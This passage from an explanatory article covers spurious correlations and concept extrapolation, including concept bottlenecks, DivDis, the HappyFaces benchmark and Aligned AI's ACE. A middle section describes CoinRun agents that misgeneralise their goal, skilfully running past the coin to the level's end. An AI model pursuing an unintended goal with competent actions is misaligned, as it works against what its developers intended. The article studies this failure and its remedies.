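At $p = 0.5$, the entropy is 1 and the model drops the residual completely. At $p = 0.99$, the entropy is about 0.08, so the model keeps about 92% of the residual. This design relies on concept predictions being less certain on unfamiliar images, as they were for a CEM on noisy CUB photographs.

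The method is weak when the model is confident but wrong, because the gate responds to confidence rather than correctness. A correction changes how the model mixes the two lists, but not how much residual they already contain. The table shows what happens in the goldfinch example after the expert corrects the wing to yellow, assuming the global part supplies the wing value and the residual supplies the corrupted −5.

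| Model's original probability of a yellow wing | Share of residual kept | Score after correction | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (undecided) | 0% | 2.0 | Goldfinch |
| 0.3 | 12% | 1.4 | Goldfinch |
| 0.1 | 53% | −0.7 | **Not a goldfinch** |
| 0.01 (confidently wrong) | 92% | −2.6 | **Not a goldfinch** |

To reduce overconfidence, the researchers used Platt scaling, which adjusts a trained model's probabilities to match how often it is right on held-out images. This helped on noisy images, especially with the shorter concept lists. But the held-out images came from the same source as the training images, so the adjusted probabilities can still be too confident on images from other sources.

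Noise tends to make a network less certain, but a misleading cue may leave it confident. If an encoder has learned to predict "long legs" from water, a clear picture of a songbird by a lake could lead it to predict long legs with high confidence. The gate is therefore probably better suited to degraded images than to images where a spurious correlation no longer holds. The published accuracies do not settle this, because they do not separate confident errors from uncertain ones.

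MixCEM also has two protections that do not depend on confidence. During training, it randomly drops some residuals, and an extra loss term trains it to predict the label from the global parts and the true concepts alone. Giving this term too little weight made corrections less effective on both clean and noisy images. Some of MixCEM's advantage may therefore come from learning to work without the residuals rather than from the gate.

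### How much MixCEM gains

On clean images without corrections, MixCEM was about as accurate as a CEM, with 74.5% on CUB with 22 concepts and 88.7% on AwA2 with nine. It outperformed the CEM when the researchers corrected concepts on altered images. With all nine AwA2 concepts corrected, MixCEM reached about 98% on clean photographs and 84% on noisy ones. On the noisy photographs, it beat a CEM by up to about 48 percentage points and IntCEM, a version of the CEM trained specifically to respond to corrections, by up to about 41.

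The advantage also held for blurred, rotated and rescaled pictures. When the researchers shrank the images to a quarter of their size and corrected every concept, MixCEM led the CEM and IntCEM by up to 20 points. They also trained models to judge whether 11 handwritten digits summed to more than a threshold, with concept labels for only five of the digits, and tested them on photographs of house numbers. With all five concepts corrected, MixCEM's AUC was about 31 points (out of 100) above the CEM's, though the researchers had trouble getting the CEM to learn this task at all. MixCEM's lead over ProbCBM, which represents corrected concepts with fixed values, was only about three points.

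Results were more mixed on TravelingBirds, which shuffles image backgrounds. With the shorter concept list, MixCEM was the most accurate model both with and without corrections. With all 112 concepts and no corrections, the plain CBM and ProbCBM did better than MixCEM on shuffled backgrounds. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that fixed concept representations leave less room for background information to reach the label predictor. A plain bottleneck may therefore be safer when the concept list is nearly complete.

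MixCEM still needs an expert. When 5% of the colour values were corrupted and no corrections were made, it identified 29.7% of the birds in the 22-concept version of CUB, compared with 24.1% for the CEM. Its creators also note that an expert cannot correct a concept that a change in the images has made unrecognisable, and that when the list of concepts is incomplete, corrections do not always bring accuracy back to its level on clean images.

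### Corrections from labels and corrections from people

The "expert" corrections in these experiments came from dataset labels, which cover every concept, including those that a person often couldn't judge from a photograph. CUB's class-level labels, for example, describe even the parts of a bird that are hidden in the image. Some of the nine AwA2 concepts, such as "solitary", are facts about the species that a photograph may not show. The accuracy after full correction is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of what a person could achieve.

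Skirzyński and colleagues' doubts about whether correcting a bird's attributes is useful also apply here, since anyone who can supply 28 groups of correct attributes could probably look the bird up in a field guide. Knee X-rays are a more plausible use, because a radiologist can check a few findings the model got wrong and leave the rest. The fall in error from 0.44 to 0.16 suggests this could be worthwhile, but it depends on ten correct answers per image. A practical test would have to measure how often radiologists correct the right findings, how much time this takes, and whether they grade the knee better with the model than without it.

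## Experiments that use unlabelled images to separate competing concepts

With a concept bottleneck, people must decide in advance which properties matter and label them. Another approach leaves that decision until after training. Developers collect unlabelled images from the new setting, train a network to find several rules that fit the old labels but give different predictions for the new images, and then ask a person which rule is right. Some of this work grew out of research on AI agents that learn to pursue the wrong goal.

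### The agent that runs past the coin

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions and receives a reward when it does what its developers want. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test how well agents play levels they have not seen. The agent starts at the far left, must avoid obstacles, and gets its only reward for collecting a coin at the far right.

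Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. During training, getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward, just as the shape rule and the colour rule both fit the red circles and blue squares.

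To distinguish this from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes:

$$p_{\text{goal}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad p_{\text{no goal}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $R$ is a possible goal, $d$ is a fixed pattern of behaviour without a goal, and $\eta$ is how plausible each is beforehand. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little reward but its paths are, on average, more probable under the explanation with a goal than under the one without. The researchers calculated both values in a small grid world. For a program that walked to where the goal had been during training, the negative log probabilities were 14.1 with a goal and 30 without one (lower means more probable). For a program that got stuck when its starting point moved, they were 72 and 69, so the explanation without a goal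 fitted slightly better.

Another of their experiments closely resembles the one with circles and squares. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape was the correct feature to follow. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time, so it usually followed colour.

Like an agent that pursues the wrong goal, a classifier that relies on a shortcut has learned something that works but that its developers did not intend. However, the classifier's skill is harder to separate from its goal. If a network labels a blue circle "square", it may have failed to detect the round outline, or it may have detected the outline but given colour more weight. By contrast, an agent that clears every pit and then runs past the coin clearly has the skill to reach it. The consequences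 can also differ, because a classifier's error is one wrong label, whereas an agent can take a long series of competent actions towards the wrong end. Langosco and colleagues therefore consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous than incompetence.

More varied training helps agents as well as classifiers. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level also learned to find coins elsewhere. Both remedies require rewarded levels in which the coin is not at the very end, which developers may not have.

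### Armstrong's use of "concept"

Stuart Armstrong, a cofounder of the Oxford company Aligned AI, uses "concept" for the intended meaning of a label or goal. For the label "circle", the concept is whatever the developers meant by it, whether or not anyone has annotated the properties that define a circle. This differs from the usage in concept bottlenecks, where "round" is a concept because people annotated it.

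Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, define concept extrapolation as safely extending a concept from a narrow training context to a more general one. In their example, people once defined death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain always went with it. Modern medicine can restart a heart, so these features no longer always occur together, and a police AI using the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Franklin and colleagues call this separation of correlated features "model splintering".

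A concept may reasonably be extended in more than one way. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong gives the example of temperature, which can now refer to a quantity in physics or to the sensation of feeling hot or cold. We can't tell from old uses of the word which one somebody means today, so a system has to generate the candidate meanings and then either get more information or act cautiously.

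### Smiling faces with words on them

*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes a test for image classifiers that Aligned AI based on this idea. Each picture in the HappyFaces dataset shows a face with a word written across it. In the labelled pictures, smiling faces always have the word HAPPY and other faces always have the word SAD. A classifier could therefore learn to read the expression or the word, and its developers could have wanted either.

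The unlabelled pictures include all four pairings:

| Unlabelled picture | Word rule | Expression rule |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling, HAPPY | happy | happy |
| Not smiling, SAD | sad | sad |
| Smiling, SAD | **sad** | **happy** |
| Not smiling, HAPPY | **happy** | **sad** |

The task is to produce two classifiers, one for each rule, without information about which pictures have conflicting cues. The mix rate is the share of pictures in the unlabelled set that have conflicting cues. A low mix rate makes the task harder because the network has fewer examples of these conflicts.

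The final test uses equal numbers of the four pairings of word and expression, so two classifiers can average 75% without separating the two concepts. Classifiers that are right whenever the word and the expression match, and guess otherwise, score 50% + 25% = 75%. Two copies of the word classifier also average 75%, since they are right about every word and half of the expressions.

### A loss that rewards independent answers

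Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed a method for this kind of problem, DivDis. It uses one network with several output layers, or heads, each of which gives its own answer. The training loss has three parts:

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} I(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D(\hat{y}_i)$$

The first part is the usual loss on the labelled images, so every head $f_i$ has to fit the labels. The other two use only the heads' predictions $\hat{y}_i$ on the unlabelled images. $I$ is the mutual information between two heads, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

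$$I(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p_1(a)\,p_2(b)}$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of images for which head 1 predicts $a$ and head 2 predicts $b$, while $p_1(a)$ and $p_2(b)$ are the shares for each head alone. $D$ is a balance penalty that grows as a head's mix of predictions moves away from the mix the developers expect.

Suppose there are 100 unlabelled photos, 25 of each pairing, and the developers expect half to be "happy". The table shows the two quantities for several pairs of heads, with the balance penalties added together.

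| Head 1 answers "happy" if | Head 2 answers "happy" if | Photos they disagree on | Mutual information | Balance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word is HAPPY | The word is HAPPY | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| The word is HAPPY | The word is SAD | 100 | 0.69 | 0 |
| The word is HAPPY | Always | 50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| The word is HAPPY and the face smiles | Either is true | 50 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| The word is HAPPY | The face smiles | 50 | 0 | 0 |

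Rewarding disagreement alone would favour the second row, in which both heads read the word and one reverses its answer. Lee and colleagues chose independence to avoid this, because a reversed answer is as predictable as a copied one. The balance penalty rules out a head that gives the same answer to every unlabelled photo. Only the two intended rules have no penalty.

The method is less suitable when the cues rarely conflict. If only 10 of the 100 photos have mismatched cues, split evenly, the intended rules give the same answer for the other 90, and their mutual information is 0.37. A balanced pair of heads has to disagree on 50 photos to bring this to zero. Training then pushes the heads to disagree on photos where the word and the expression match, while the labels push them to agree on such photos. This probably explains why DivDis tended to work best in the benchmark at a mix rate of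 around 50%.

### How many labels it takes to choose

Once the heads differ, someone has to choose between them. In the balanced example, the two intended rules disagree on 50 of the 100 photos, and a label for any one of these is enough to decide. If a person labels a photo showing a smiling face and the word SAD as "happy", the expression rule is right. Labelling a photo showing a smiling face and the word HAPPY would not help, because both rules predict "happy".

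Lee and colleagues rank the unlabelled images by how much the heads disagree and request labels for the top-ranked ones. Choosing images at random is less efficient, especially at low mix rates. If 10 of 100 photos are conflicting, a random sample of 16 would include at least one of them about 84% of the time. Real heads also make ordinary mistakes, so a single label may be misleading. Most of the experiments used 16 labels.

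People can sometimes choose the right head without labelling any new images. In one experiment, heat maps of the image regions that influenced each head showed that one head relied on a handwritten digit and the other on a photograph beside it. Anyone who knew which part the label referred to could choose the right head from a single training image.

### What DivDis achieved

Shah and colleagues' images of a digit above a vehicle are a natural test for DivDis, because four CNNs had relied entirely on the digit. When the digit and the vehicle always matched in the labelled images, other methods did no better than guessing (50%) on unmatched test images, while DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy. One well-chosen label was enough to pick the better head.

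Lee and colleagues also removed every counterexample from the Waterbirds training set. DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained separately. Choosing the better of the two networks raised the latter figure only to 36.0%, so the benefit came mainly from training the heads to differ. With four labels from the new setting, DivDis also beat last-layer retraining with 128 labels, but DivDis had an advantage because only it used the unlabelled images.

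The comparison on tissue slides is fairer because the other methods also had unlabelled images from hospitals missing from the labelled data. DivDis detected tumours with 90.4% accuracy, while the five alternatives ranged from 67.7% to 86.7%. This is also better evidence that the method could be useful in practice, because the images were not constructed to contain two clear cues.

The results on photographs of celebrities were weaker. The table compares DivDis with "just train twice", which gives extra weight to a first network's errors, on the original datasets. Developers choose the settings for both methods by checking accuracy on a separate set of images. They can check either accuracy on the worst group, which requires group labels such as the background, or average accuracy.

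| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds: settings chosen by worst group | Waterbirds: settings chosen by average | Celebrities: settings chosen by worst group | Celebrities: settings chosen by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just train twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| DivDis | 85.6% | 81.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

DivDis is attractive mainly when nobody has labelled the groups. With group labels, Just Train Twice does about as well as DivDis on Waterbirds and much better on the celebrity photographs.

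On HappyFaces, Aligned AI reported that its own methods reached 92.5% accuracy at a mix rate of 10%, and a normalised average of 0.903 over mix rates from 0% to 30%. These figures are well above 75%, but the company designed the benchmark and ran the comparison itself, and it had not yet published its methods. The word and the expression also occupy different parts of each image, which makes them unusually easy to separate. A reader asked what would stop contestants from cropping out each part, and was told that this would be cheating because it uses human knowledge of the cues. Such knowledge would be useful in a practical product, as it was in the bird networks that received a separate crop for each body part.

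Written words are still a realistic source of error, as CLIP's trouble with misleading text in images shows.

### A tank detector that measured brightness

According to an old story, the Pentagon trained a network to find tanks hidden among trees. It worked on photographs held back for testing but failed on a new set, because all the original tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman call the story apocryphal in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*.

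They recreated it with the weather reversed, using tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark ones. They fine-tuned a CLIP image model on these pictures, and it separated the two classes perfectly in a sample of 30 training images. They then gave it unlabelled pictures in which brightness was less closely linked to tanks. In a sample of 30 of these, more than half of the pictures it classified as "tank" had no tank.

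Aligned AI's algorithm used the unlabelled pictures to find a second classifier. To show how the two classifiers differed, the researchers displayed the pictures on which the classifiers disagreed most. A person could see from two of these pictures that the new classifier was detecting tanks. This is a useful way to explain a classifier because it works even if nobody has named the feature the classifier uses.

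The experiment shows that a modern pretrained model can make the mistake in the story, but it is much weaker evidence for the remedy, because Leask and colleagues present sample pictures without accuracy figures and do not explain the algorithm. A reader who asked for technical details was told that a later paper would provide them.

### The claimed solution to CoinRun

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied the company's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) to the agent that runs past the coin. The experiment had several stages:

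1. They trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end.
2. The agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward. It moved mainly to the right and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each level.
3. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin.
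4. A person looked at an image that scored highly under each function and chose the one that showed the correct goal.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on the new kind of level, using the chosen function as its reward.

A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and pursued the average of the two functions. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins:

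| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that moves and jumps right at random | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent after one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The baseline is essential because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. The standard agent's small advantage over the baseline could come entirely from avoiding monsters and pits.

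With so many test levels, chance differences between levels cannot explain the gains. Extra practice probably does not explain them either, since the additional training was only 0.05% of the original amount. However, a standard agent with the same extra practice would have been a better control. In one example, the ACE agent turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. The results suggest that ACE at least partly changed the agent's goal.

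The word "solving" in the paper's title is too strong, because the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The paper gives no score for an agent trained with the true reward on randomly placed coins, so we cannot tell how many of the misses were due to a wrong goal and how many to a lack of skill. A person's choice between two goals also gives a lot of information about the reward, although the paper claims to use no new reward information. The prudent agent's smaller gain is the fairer measure of what ACE achieved without that help.

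The numbers are best read as a company's report on its own product. The paper calls ACE proprietary and does not explain how it produces the two reward functions, so other researchers could not repeat the experiment from the paper alone. Armstrong and colleagues say that a co-author of Langosco and colleagues' paper considered their scoring method reasonable, but this is not a replication. *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough* (Kahn, 2023) quotes only the company's founders and makes the achievement conditional on whether it "holds up in real-world testing".

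### Is this still generalisation?

A network that has already received images from the new setting has had some preparation for it. A commenter on the HappyFaces benchmark argued that the task is closer to clustering, because one could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups, find the two that resemble the labelled pictures, and label the other two in both possible ways. The benchmark's creators replied that they meant it as a simplified model of monitoring, in which software helps engineers detect and correct unexpected changes after a system is deployed.

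That is a reasonable purpose, but it limits what we can conclude from the results. A hospital that buys a diagnostic network could collect unlabelled X-rays for a month, retrain the network and have a radiologist label the disputed cases. A driverless car that meets an unfamiliar situation at speed cannot do the same. Armstrong told Kahn that ACE made good progress with about 25 examples instead of 50, and that the company hoped eventually to need none, which the published experiment did not test.

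DivDis used extra unlabelled images, while the concept bottleneck in the TravelingBirds experiment received no images with shuffled backgrounds before the test. DivDis's higher accuracy on Waterbirds therefore does not show that it is the better method.

### Why two rules may not be enough

People designed HappyFaces to have two cues, and in the AXRP interview Armstrong acknowledges that the number two is a human judgement. He describes images with one handwritten digit above another, labelled "zero" if both are zeros and "one" if both are ones. People see two cues, the upper and lower digits, but every curve of either digit also predicts the label. He answers that the unlabelled images determine which distinctions matter. If whole digits vary independently but their curves do not, the network only needs to separate the digits.

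This answer works if the unlabelled images separate only a few cues, but real images may separate many. Even CoinRun has more than two plausible goals. Langosco and colleagues let an agent pass through the wall at the end of the level to test whether it was heading for the wall or just going right. It continued through the wall in all 114 cases. Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, so two parts of the agent had learned different substitutes for the coin.

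Lee and colleagues tested a case with four cues, using images made of four small pictures that all predicted the label. They then measured how well the best head could classify each kind of picture:

| | Handwritten digit | House number | Item of clothing | Photograph of an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| Four heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Reference score for each cue | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

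Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the method hardly found the rule for photographs even with four heads. If that had been the intended rule, no amount of labelling would have helped, because none of the heads had learned it. Lee and colleagues note that the number of heads has to be right, but a developer will seldom know how many cues predict a label.

Two findings from 2026 add to this concern. If one head relied on compression traces like those in Stojnić and colleagues' experiment, a person might not understand what distinguished the disputed images. Labels would still show that the head was wrong, but not why. If a spurious cue had suppressed the correct feature during training, as in the analysis of the XOR problem, a new head would have no correct feature to use. DivDis trains the shared layers along with the heads, so its loss may help preserve a second feature, but the poor results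 for photographs suggest that this doesn't always happen.

### When the cues never come apart

If every unlabelled smiling face also has the word HAPPY on it, classifying by the word gives the same answers as classifying by the expression, so the unlabelled images cannot separate the two rules. A model that uses the word makes no errors on those images, but it will fail as soon as the word and the expression conflict. Similarly, if every X-ray of a collapsed lung from a hospital's wards shows a chest tube, unlabelled ward images would not reveal that a model relies on the tube. Images taken in the emergency department before treatment could reveal it, because they show collapsed lungs without tubes.

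The prudent strategy has the same limit, since a system cannot hedge between two rules it has never distinguished. A new value can also require a decision that neither rule covers. If the unlabelled faces include one with the word ANGRY, a person has to decide what the label should mean, as with temperature.

Developers can sometimes create the missing variation by editing pictures. Images such as SUB's yellow-crowned blue jays could help to separate "has a blue crown" from "is a blue jay" without a crown label for every picture. A concept encoder would have two heads for "blue crown", and a person would label only the pictures on which the two heads gave different answers. This would combine Armstrong's sense of "concept" with the annotated kind, but developers would have to make sure that neither head had merely learned to recognise edited pictures.
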